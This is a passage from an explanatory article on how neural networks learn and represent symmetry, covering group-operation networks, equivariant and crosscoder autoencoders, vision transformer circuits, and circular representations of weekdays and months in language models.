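P_ab(4, 5) = Σₖ P_a(4, k) P_b(k, 5).

The sum is 1 if b sends object 5 to some place k and a sends k to 4. The coset neurons perform the same computation, with one neuron for each k. These tables consist of a constant part and a single four-dimensional irreducible representation, so a coset neuron's weights can lie almost entirely in that representation.

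Finding irreducible representations in the weights therefore doesn't show that a network multiplies matrices. The two groups of researchers disagree about what the hidden neurons do with these representations. Both knew the symmetry exactly, had every weight, and tested their explanations with experiments, yet they described different algorithms for the same task, so knowing a network's symmetry isn't enough to identify its mechanism.

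### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used mathematical proof to test explanations of these networks. It is easy to find a network's accuracy on S₅ by running it on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of inputs, but they aimed to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation by using an explanation of the weights as a short cut. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee becomes useless.

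Symmetry can reduce such a short cut to checking a single pair. In an idealised network, the score for the answer c is exactly χ(abc⁻¹). The character doesn't change when a is replaced with ga, b with bh and c with gch, where g and h are any members of the group. So if the network is right about one pair, it is right about every pair that these replacements can reach, and they can reach all 14,400 pairs from a single one.

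A trained network differs from the ideal, so a proof also has to bound how much the residual can change the scores. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0. If the residual changes each score by at most 0.9, the right answer gets at least 1.1 and every wrong answer gets at most 0.9, so the network is always correct. If the researchers can only prove a bound of 1.1, they can't guarantee that the network is always correct, even if it never makes a mistake. This test avoids the problem with reporting the residual as a share of the weights, because it checks whether the residual can change an answer.

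The explanation that Wu and colleagues tested combines elements of both earlier ones. It describes the hidden neurons using a small set of vectors, taken from a representation of the group, that the group's members rearrange among themselves. For the triangle, these could be the three arrows from the centre to the corners. The arrows are vectors in the plane on which the two-by-two matrices act, and where a symmetry sends a given corner determines which coset that symmetry belongs to. In the terms of symmetric families, the three arrows are an orbit, and one of them can serve as the template.

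For networks trained on S₅, the resulting proof ran about three times as fast as checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which is good evidence that those explanations left out something necessary. It doesn't prove them false, since a cleverer proof might have succeeded. The 55% of networks without a strong guarantee might work differently, or the limit on their residuals might have been too loose.

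A threefold saving is small compared with the ideal case, in which 14,400 pairs reduce to one. Even when the task's symmetry is exact and known, most of the verification work goes into the irregular part of the weights.

### Multiplication without inverses

Every transformation in a group can be undone, but multiplication modulo a composite number sometimes can't be. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so the answer doesn't determine which number was multiplied by 3. The scoring formula χ(abc⁻¹) also fails here, because 12 has no inverse.

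Chen and colleagues asked what a small transformer learns in this case. Their hypothesis starts from the known fact that, when a modulus has no repeated prime factor, the numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with it form a group under multiplication. For example, the numbers modulo 15 whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. In this group, 6 acts as the identity, since 6 × 3 = 3, 6 × 9 = 9 and 6 × 12 = 12. The inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 6.

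The network could therefore find the class of the answer first, then score each candidate in that class using the candidate's local inverse. For 4 × 3, the answer is in the class of 3. The candidate 12 has local inverse 3, and 4 × 3 × 3 = 6 modulo 15. Since 6 is the local identity, 12 gets the highest score.

Chen and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. The 165 numbers fall into eight classes. The researchers measured how much of each class's stored representation a few frequencies could account for, and how closely the predicted scores fitted the real ones:

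| Shared divisor | Numbers in class | Main frequencies | Share of representation | Share of variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | – | – | 99.4% |

The results for the representations are most impressive in the two largest classes, where about a tenth to a sixth of the frequencies account for nearly everything. In the class of 11, the main frequencies are more than half of those available, so it is less impressive that they account for a high share.

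The scores show the opposite trend, with the poorest fit in the class of 1. That class contains the numbers that have inverses, so the original theory for groups should apply to it directly. The missing 29% therefore can't be due to the lack of inverses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may also distort the waves or apply class-specific corrections.

The classes also share parts. Those of 3 and 5 both contain a ten-step cycle, and in one neuron the researchers examined, both use the same frequencies along it. The network seems to build larger classes from reusable pieces, so a researcher who understands the ten-step cycle can recognise it in several places.

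How the network finds the right class is less certain. Attention heads move information from the inputs to the position of the answer. One of the network's four heads follows the boundaries between classes, and the other three show finer waves within classes. But a second network without attention learned the task faster and did just as well, so attention can't be essential to this step. Chen and colleagues also stress that their evidence is only correlational, because they didn't alter the network to see whether its answers changed as the theory predicts.

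When the modulus has a repeated prime factor, some classes of numbers may not even form local groups. Modulo 12, the numbers 2 and 10 are in the same class because each has greatest common divisor 2 with 12. But 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 10 = 8 and 10 × 10 = 4, and both 4 and 8 have greatest common divisor 4 with 12. Every product falls outside the class, so the class has no local identity or inverses. About 39% of whole numbers have a repeated prime factor, and Chen and colleagues leave open what a network does with such moduli.

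## Automated search for symmetric features

Cataloguing InceptionV1's families by looking through its neurons one at a time took months and missed any family member that superposition had spread across several neurons, such as some of the curve detectors. A sparse autoencoder can recover these members, but it produces a long, unsorted list of features, and someone still has to work out which are rotated copies of one another. Group crosscoders and equivariant sparse autoencoders do part of this sorting by building a chosen symmetry into the autoencoder. More recent methods look for families without requiring the symmetry to be specified in advance.

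### Group crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations from one shared list of features. Researchers developed it to find features that persist across layers or that two models share. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) instead used it on activations from transformed versions of the same image. The 32 transformations form a group made up of 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and 16 reflections.

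1. Run InceptionV1 on all 32 versions of an ImageNet photograph.
2. Pick ten points in the fifth layer's activation maps, favouring points with strong activations and avoiding the edges. Find the same points in each transformed version. Each point then has 32 lists of activations, with 480 numbers in each list.
3. Give the encoder only the list for the original image, x₀. It computes the features f = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ).
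4. Have the decoder predict all 32 lists from those features: x̂ = W_d f + b_d.
5. Train both parts to reduce the prediction error, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

Each feature's dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks. One block describes what the feature adds to the activations for the original image, another what it adds when the image is rotated by 22.5 degrees, and so on. The blocks record how the layer responds to each transformation, so Gorton didn't need to know in advance how the transformations permute the layer's neurons.

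To see how this reveals families, suppose a layer has four curve neurons, c₁ to c₄, oriented at steps of 90 degrees, and two line neurons, l₁ and l₂. The table shows which neuron fires after each rotation for three features.

| Feature | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
| Curve B | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₁ |
| Line | l₁ | l₂ | l₁ | l₂ |

Curves A and B differ in every block, so the ordinary cosine similarity between their dictionary entries is 0. If we move B's blocks one place to the right, with the last one wrapping round to the front, the similarity is 1. Gorton's score tries every such rearrangement and keeps the best:

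S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ).

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are two dictionary entries, and g rearranges the blocks without changing the numbers inside them.

Comparing a single feature's blocks with each other reveals its rotational symmetry. Curve A has four different blocks, so it repeats only after 360 degrees. The line's first and third blocks are the same, so it repeats after 180 degrees. Gorton plotted the similarities between all the blocks for three features of decreasing curvature and found this difference in the trained network. The plots make it possible to determine automatically whether a family should cover a full circle or half of one.

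Gorton checked whether the score sorted features into families by plotting them with UMAP, a method designed to project high-dimensional data into two dimensions while keeping similar items close together. The clusters largely matched the families earlier researchers had proposed for this layer. Some clusters were also ordered internally, including one of corners and divots in which the features varied gradually in how angular or curved they were. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct groups.

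That comparison favours the crosscoder, because the two plots used different measures of similarity. The measure for the crosscoder's features included a search over all 32 transformations, while the measure for the ordinary features was plain cosine similarity, which would separate curves A and B. The clearer clusters might therefore come from the search rather than the crosscoder. An appendix describes a method that would allow a fairer comparison. It runs an ordinary autoencoder on all 32 versions of each image, records when each feature fires, and applies the same kind of search to these records. Gorton had worked on this method earlier but left out its results.

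Clusters judged by eye are also weak evidence, since UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The paper doesn't report how many features were grouped into the right family, and it covers one layer of one network, which researchers already knew well. It doesn't examine the connections between layers either, so it doesn't show that the clusters belong to equivariant circuits.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

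A group crosscoder stores every transformed version of every feature, which for this layer means 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers per feature. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, store one version and learn a rule that produces the others. They start from the usual hypothesis that a layer's activations ψ(x) are a sum of a few feature directions Dᵢ, in amounts z(x)ᵢ. They then assume that transforming the image changes the directions but not the amounts:

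ψ(gx) = Σᵢ z(x)ᵢ ρ(g)Dᵢ.

The same matrix ρ(g) acts on every feature. Each Dᵢ is thus a template, and ρ(g) generates its transformed copies.

For quarter turns, one matrix M is enough, because p turns correspond to Mᵖ. Erdogan and Lucic fit M by minimising

‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖².

They add a second matrix, R, when the group includes flips. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted similar maps in 2014 but didn't combine them with a search for features. Because M can mix neurons freely, it can describe a family whose members are all in superposition.

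A separate step trains the autoencoder to ignore the transformation. For each image, the researchers choose one version as the standard, or "canonical", one. Write E for the encoder and A for the whole autoencoder, which encodes a list of activations and then reconstructs it. If x is the canonical image and gx a transformed version, the three losses they tried are

- **canonical:** ‖ψ(x) − A(ψ(gx))‖², which asks the autoencoder to reconstruct the canonical activations from the transformed ones
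- **latent:** the ordinary reconstruction error for x, plus λ‖E(ψ(x)) − E(ψ(gx))‖², which penalises any change in the features
- **output:** the ordinary reconstruction error for x, plus λ‖A(ψ(x)) − A(ψ(gx))‖², which penalises any change in the reconstruction.

Applying M to the output the right number of times then recovers the activations for the transformed image.

This scheme suits a single object that can appear at any angle, such as a galaxy or a blood cell. It suits photographs less well, because the same photograph can contain a curve that faces up and a curve that faces right. No single rotation of the whole image can account for both, so the dictionary still needs both curves, and an equivariant autoencoder would not reduce InceptionV1's curve detectors to a single feature. A researcher could use M to check whether one curve feature is a rotated copy of another, much as Gorton's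 score does.

### How much the learned map explains

The method assumes that a learned matrix can predict how a rotation changes the activations. Erdogan and Lucic tested this on five networks, comparing the matrix's predictions with a baseline that predicts no change. The table gives the share of variance that the matrix and the baseline each explain for quarter turns. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the baseline's unexplained variance that the matrix explains.

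| Network and images | No change | Learned map | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 66.8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt, galaxies | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

The assumption works very well in the two small networks, which the researchers had trained on the shapes themselves. In the larger pretrained networks, the activations changed much less, so even the baseline scored highly, and a high explained variance means little without comparing it to that baseline. For galaxies, the learned map explains 94.2% of the variance, but only about a third of what the baseline leaves unexplained. The rest might follow a more complicated rule or no simple rule at all. By comparison, Sun predicted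 the effect of changing an object's hue with errors less than a tenth of those from assuming no change.

### Reconstruction and useful features

Erdogan and Lucic found that reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of a sparse autoencoder, can be misleading. Their clearest test used artificial 16-dimensional activations, built from between 8 and 32 known features and a matrix whose fourth power is the identity. As the number of features rose, equivariant autoencoders matched the true features more closely than ordinary ones and better detected when each was present, even though their reconstructions were worse. With larger groups, they also outperformed group crosscoders on these two measures, using far fewer parameters. However, the artificial data followed the modified hypothesis exactly, which favours a method built on it.

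Good reconstructions can come from bad features. For example, suppose the true features A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary could instead contain the mixtures (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. These reconstruct every combination of A and B perfectly, but when A is present alone, both mixtures have an activation of 0.71. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves the general version for a linear autoencoder. Rotating its directions among themselves doesn't change the reconstruction. A classifier that uses all the features loses nothing, but one restricted to a few features can lose a lot, and so can a person who reads them one at a time.

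According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the penalty that keeps most features at zero removes nearly all of this freedom, leaving only renumberings and changes of sign. But the penalty may still lead to the wrong features. When feature A occurs alone, the true dictionary has a total activation of 1, while one whose entries mix A and B has 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the true one. When A and B always occur together in equal amounts, the totals are 2 and 1.41, and the penalty is lower for the mixture. Rotated data makes mistakes more likely, since an ordinary autoencoder has to represent every feature at every orientation. If it has too few entries, it learns mixtures, and if it has many more, the entries overlap heavily.

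Erdogan and Lucic next used small classifiers called probes to measure how useful the features of real networks were. They tested the probes on 180 yes-or-no questions about images with four shapes, one in each quarter. The table shows average F1 scores for probes that could use either one feature or 16. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The group consisted of quarter turns and flips, the equivariant autoencoder used the latent loss, and the ordinary autoencoder had four times as many features.

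| Question | One feature: ordinary | One feature: equivariant | 16 features: ordinary | 16 features: equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Does it have a given orientation? | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Is it in a given position? | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Does it have both? | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The large advantage on orientation probably overstates the quality of the features. An equivariant autoencoder's features ignore orientation by design, so this information has to come from M. To apply M the right number of times, the experimenter must already know how far the image has turned, which gives the probe much of the answer, and the ordinary autoencoder gets no such help. The top row is a fairer comparison because whether a shape is present doesn't depend on orientation. In that row, the equivariant autoencoder has a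 clear advantage with one feature and almost none with 16. On position, the ordinary autoencoder does better when the probe has 16 features. The detailed scores for the shapes don't include group crosscoders, so it isn't clear how the two symmetric methods compare on this task.

The experiments with galaxies and blood cells avoid the problem with M, because their labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the autoencoders' features. The datasets contained 10,000 images of galaxies in four classes and 41,906 images of blood cells in 18 classes. Equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate probes on both datasets. For galaxies, these probes were as accurate as one trained directly on the network's activations. Ordinary autoencoders still reconstructed the activations better.

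In the two small networks for shapes, though, equivariant autoencoders generally beat ordinary ones of the same size on both reconstruction and usefulness, so the two don't always conflict. The best loss also varied by dataset. The latent loss gave the least accurate equivariant probes for galaxies but the most accurate for blood cells, so someone with a new dataset would probably have to try all three losses.

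Interpretability researchers also need to know whether the network organises its own calculations around the symmetry, and better probes don't show this. A galaxy's class doesn't depend on its angle, so discarding the angle helps a classifier either way. To test whether the network does this, researchers would have to change the features inside it and see whether its behaviour changed as predicted.

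### When the transformation isn't known

Both methods require the user to choose the group before training, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to find unexpected families. A crosscoder trained on rotations and reflections can't show that another family varies in hue, and no group fits a family such as short-snouted and long-snouted dogs.

The transformation doesn't have to belong to a group, which helps somewhat. In *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) edited photographs with an image generator, for example to turn on a car's headlights or change the colour of its wheel rims. They then fitted a single matrix to predict the new activations from the old ones at each position. For rotations and mirror images, they first moved the activations to their new positions. In two networks trained to classify images, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the matrix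 often predicted the effect on new photographs nearly as well as a much more flexible model did. It was less consistent in DINOv3, which learned without labels. It reliably predicted the effect of adding an object, such as a teddy bear, only in the deepest layers. The user still has to choose the edit, and the matrix doesn't identify which features change.

Other researchers have developed ways to discover a symmetry from data, but these don't yet provide an automatic search for feature families. *LieDiscover* (2026) notes that many of them focus on linear transformations. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) tested its method on synthetic data and simulated physical systems with known symmetries, not on a trained network's activations. Erdogan and Lucic judged that one method, which learns a matrix for each member of a group, would need too many parameters for activations with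 around a thousand dimensions.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, applied automated symmetry discovery to pretrained transformers. But they looked for changes to the weights that leave the loss the same, such as doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights. Such a symmetry doesn't show that two neurons detect the same curve at different angles.

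Another approach is to find the family first and work out the transformation afterwards. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the clue is which features fire together. Let sᵢ be 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. The researchers fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ),

where hᵢ accounts for how often each feature fires and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two features. A positive J means that they tend to fire together, and a negative J that they tend to exclude each other. Features that divide up one continuous quantity, such as the angle of a curve, often exclude each other, so strong links of either sign suggest a family.

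On a language model, this method recovered known families, including colours and temperatures. It also found a family that the researchers hadn't looked for, about the uncertainty of scientific measurements. In a small comparison with nine features from three families, links of this kind separated the families clearly, while the cosine similarity of the features' directions did not. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things obscure the pattern. The links also don't show how one family member turns into the next.

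*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) changes the autoencoder to avoid splitting the family. Its dictionary consists of blocks of several directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use all its directions, in positive or negative amounts. A circle of orientations fits into a block with two directions, as the points (cos θ, sin θ), whereas an ordinary autoencoder tends to use a separate feature for each part of the circle. On artificial data with known families, the blocks accounted for 93–97% of the variation in each family, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder.

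In InceptionV1, one block with 16 directions responded to drawn curves at every orientation, although nobody had specified rotation during training. As the curve rotated, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, which the researchers split into Fourier components. Components with one, two and three cycles per rotation accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The two-cycle component has the same value for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, so it represents orientation without distinguishing opposite directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that the individual curve neurons and the features Gorton found later sample the same continuous structure.

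Reconstruction accuracy is again a poor guide for choosing the block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the number of bits needed to describe the activations to a fixed accuracy. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 30 directions separately out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. Larger blocks therefore reduce the bits needed to specify what is active, but they need more bits to record the amounts inside each block. For DINOv3, the total was lowest with two to four directions per block.

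In the InceptionV1 study, the researchers still used rotation to interpret the block. They identified it by drawing curves at every angle, as in the original study, and they chose this layer because they already knew what it should contain. They didn't test how altering the block would change InceptionV1's output. In DINOv3, they found blocks for brightness and shadow by rendering objects under a moving sun and ranking the blocks by how closely they followed the lighting.

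A researcher who has no variable to test can synthesise images for different points within a block and look at what changes. Along one block in DINOv3, the images changed smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower. This family has no obvious symmetry group, and a person still had to look at the images to recognise what varied.

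## Repeated structure in transformers and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks that classify photographs, but today's large language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of words. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small ordinary networks, process each token separately.

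Like a convolutional network, a transformer uses the same weights at every position. In the simplest design, shuffling the tokens would shuffle the outputs in the same way. Designers break this symmetry by adding position encodings, numbers that mark where each token is, because word order and the layout of an image matter. Any other symmetry has to be learned, and it isn't obvious what that would be for text. Sentences can't be rotated like images, and reversing their words usually destroys their meaning.

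Three claims about symmetry can each be true without the others. The data may have a symmetry, as when photographs contain curves at every angle. The activations may have a matching shape, such as a ring of detectors. The weights may repeat in a pattern that matches the symmetry. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, there was evidence of all three.

### Curves and positions in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers three image models: a standard vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify photographs, DINOv2, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. All three are "base" size, with about 86 million parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer and labelled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand.

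Many features in the early layers respond to patterns within a single patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the grid of patches. A shift of a few pixels can split a corner between patches, and the feature then stops responding.

The researchers found curve detectors in the ViT's second layer. They drew curves of many angles and curvatures and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Each feature preferred one angle, and together the features covered the full circle, which the researchers describe as a form of rotational equivariance. Bruintjes and colleagues measured low equivariance in the early layers of a vision transformer, but the two results are compatible because a few features hardly affect a layer's average. However, the curve test recorded only the highest activation at each angle, so a feature that misses nine out of ten curves at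 its preferred angle can score as well as one that detects them all.

The researchers also found features that respond to a patch's position, whatever the patch contains. To identify them, they measured how much a feature's firing depends on position:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ rₚ log(rₚ/r) + (1 − rₚ) log((1 − rₚ)/(1 − r)) ].

Here T is the number of patches, rₚ is how often the feature fires at patch p, and r is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. In a 14 by 14 grid of patches, a feature that always fires in one row and never elsewhere scores about 0.26, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. In early layers, these features pick out single rows, columns or patches. In later layers they cover broader areas, and together they cover the whole image.

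Position features form a family, but not an orbit under shifts of the photograph. The feature for the left column fires in the left column whether or not the photograph has shifted. The position encoding, which the designers supplied, changes from one member of the family to the next.

To trace how features build on one another, the researchers estimated the importance of each connection as

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′),

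where u is the earlier feature's activation, u′ is its median, d is the later feature's activation and m is the output to be explained. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 3, the connection contributes 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. Starting from the output, the researchers kept the most important features in each layer and worked backwards.

For a detector of upper-half curves, this method showed that colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and lines and curves together feed a more complex curve detector. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same way, which is good evidence that the sequence doesn't depend on convolution. The evidence for repeated weights is much weaker, because the method averages each feature over all the patches and so discards the spatial arrangement that made the rotated grids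 in InceptionV1 easy to recognise. To establish the motif, researchers would have to recover that arrangement for several orientations and show that one template produces them all.

The researchers measured how well a circuit C explains the full model G by its faithfulness,

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is a circuit with no features. The table gives the average over circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them.

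| Parts of the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Features give a more compact explanation than neurons. But the figures average over sizes, so they don't mean that a diagram with three features per layer reproduces 94% of the ViT's behaviour. The circuits also contain error terms for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, up to 15% of the variation in a layer. One such term contributes to a feature for the left side of objects, so part of that circuit remains unexplained.

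### Fewer connections without repeated ones

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, simplified vision transformers at a coarser level, using circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. For each class of image, they took photographs of the object and made copies with the object erased and the background filled in. They then went through the connections one at a time, replacing each one's signal with the signal from the altered photograph, and removed the connection if the score for the correct class hardly changed.

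Żukowska and colleagues found that, in a ViT of the same base size, a circuit with fewer than 10% of the connections was enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class. By a rough count, their simplified diagram of such a network has about 2,000 connections, so the circuit keeps fewer than about 200. Accuracy on one class is a lenient test, since a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%. However, the researchers could also combine the circuits for different classes to tell those classes apart without further training.

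They also tested whether a circuit could be used to change a model's behaviour. Writing a misleading word on a photograph often makes CLIP misidentify the object. Suppressing the signal for the added text along the circuit they had found reduced this attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%. Doing the same with random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect.

The large reduction in connections comes from discarding them, not from finding copies. Circuits for similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, share more connections than circuits for unrelated classes. Both classes use the same weights for these shared connections, so they aren't a motif, which repeats a pattern across different weights. Each connection also carries a list of several hundred numbers, and the circuit doesn't identify the features in that list.

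The circuit found for a class isn't unique. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with different photographs, the circuits had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. Two circuits of 200 connections with an overlap of 0.6 would share only 150. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the network. If they are right, an accurate circuit is only one of several that would work.

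### Why weekdays and months form circles

Text can have a symmetry if we change words instead of moving them. For example, we can replace every weekday in a sentence with the next one, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and Sunday becomes Monday. Seven such shifts restore the original, so these shifts form a cyclic group, like the rotations of the curve detectors. Text has this symmetry to the extent that the shifted sentences are as common as the originals.

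Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. For a circle of seven days, number the days from 0 and put day k at the point

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)).

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Moving forward one day from any day is a rotation by 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees. The similarity between two days, measured by the dot product of their points, depends only on how far apart they are in the week. It is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for a gap of two days and −0.90 for a gap of three. The table of 49 similarities is therefore circulant, with only four distinct values.

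Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such circles come from. They begin with word embeddings, simple models that give every word a list of numbers based only on which words occur near it. For words i and j, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their frequencies and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which they occur close together. The table

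Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

records whether the pair occurs together more or less often than chance would predict. Earlier work showed that the embeddings capture the largest patterns in this table. If Mᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between two months, the part of the table for months is circulant, and its patterns are the Fourier waves of a symmetric family.

As an invented example, let M be 1 for a weekday with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. After subtracting what all seven days have in common, three pairs of waves remain:

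| Cycles per week | Rotation for one day | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4° | 61.6% |
| 2 | 102.9° | 24.6% |
| 3 | 154.3° | 13.8% |

A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows a circle because the slowest wave accounts for the largest share of the variance. The other waves bend the circle into further dimensions, which researchers call ripples.

Karkada and colleagues checked both the text statistics that this explanation assumes and the representations that it predicts. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and both word embeddings and a large language model represent the months in the predicted shape. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open curve, which they also found. For the positions of US states on a map, the largest patterns vary slowly across the country.

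In a further test, they deleted every entry for a pair of months from the table M, or 144 entries out of 625 million. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. (The plot left out May, which has other meanings.) "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" didn't recover it. The circle therefore comes from a large seasonal vocabulary, and a researcher who studied only the twelve month names would miss the cause.

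The proof covers word embeddings, whose weights are the word vectors themselves. In a language model, the circle is in the activations, and the theory doesn't describe the weights that produce or use it. Fixed word vectors also can't explain why the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

### Symmetry in the output weights

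Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, study the weights more directly by analyzing the last step of a language model. For example, a set of seven prompts might include "A project starts on Monday and finishes on", with the seven days of the week as possible next words. The matrix H contains the model's final activations for the seven prompts, and W contains the output weights for the seven days. Their product, Z = WH, gives each day's score after each prompt. They leave out the rest of the network, treat W and H as free to take any values within a limit on their total size, and ask which values predict the next word best.

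Suppose the right answer after "Monday" is Tuesday half the time, Wednesday 30% of the time and Thursday 20%, and these percentages shift forward one day when the starting day does. By the theorem, the best Z is exactly circulant, so its 49 scores have at most seven distinct values. The similarities between the output weights for different days also form a circulant table, as do the similarities between the activations for different prompts.

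The proof averages the table over the seven ways to shift the starting days and the answers together, the same kind of averaging that separates a template from its residual. The prediction loss is convex, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. Averaging doesn't need larger weights either. If the original table weren't circulant, the averaged table would have a lower loss or need smaller weights, so the original couldn't have been the best table within the allowed weight size.

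The theorem assumes that the symmetry is exact, that the best solution reaches the size limit, and that the model has at least as many dimensions as there are candidate words. The last condition is easy to meet for seven weekdays but not for a whole vocabulary. The symmetry is also not exact in real text, where people write about Friday and Monday differently, and the theorem doesn't bound how much a small irregularity in the data can change the weights.

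Du and colleagues compared the theory with three openly available language models, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B and RWKV7-7.2B. They report that the output weights and activations show the predicted patterns. One test used prompts such as "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is". Any model that answers these correctly has nearly circulant probabilities, whatever happens inside it, so the similarities between weights or activations are better evidence for the theory.

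A circulant table of similarities between the days of the week can mean that the days form a circle or just that they are all equally different. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size used in Mistral-7B, random vectors are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64. If seven such vectors have equal lengths, their similarities are all nearly the same, so their table is also nearly circulant. Similarities that fall as days get further apart in the weekly cycle would support the circle.

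The same problem affects a second theorem, which covers interchangeable words such as "fork", "knife", "plate", "cup" and "glass". It predicts that the output weight vectors for these words have equal lengths and that the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. For five words, every pair of vectors should have a cosine of −1/4 after subtracting the average of the five. Five random vectors in a high-dimensional space come close to this without any training.

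### One curve in place of many features

Activations arranged in a circle can simplify a network even if no weights repeat. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, a later layer can turn any day into the next with the same 51.4-degree rotation, so one matrix replaces seven separate rules. InceptionV1 needs separate copies of a feature because of its ReLUs, but the residual stream has no ReLU of its own, so it can represent a circle directly. If this reasoning is right, researchers should expect to find circles in the residual stream and families of copies among the neurons inside MLPs.

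Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of description to a counting task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). A language model writing text with a fixed line width has to predict when to start a new line. According to Karkada and colleagues, the model represents the relevant quantity as a rippled curve and uses the curve's geometry to determine when to break the line.

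An invented example shows what a curve saves. Suppose a line has up to 80 characters, and let n be the number so far. Separate features for every count would need 80 directions. Two waves need only four numbers:

(cos 2.25°n, sin 2.25°n, cos 18°n, sin 18°n).

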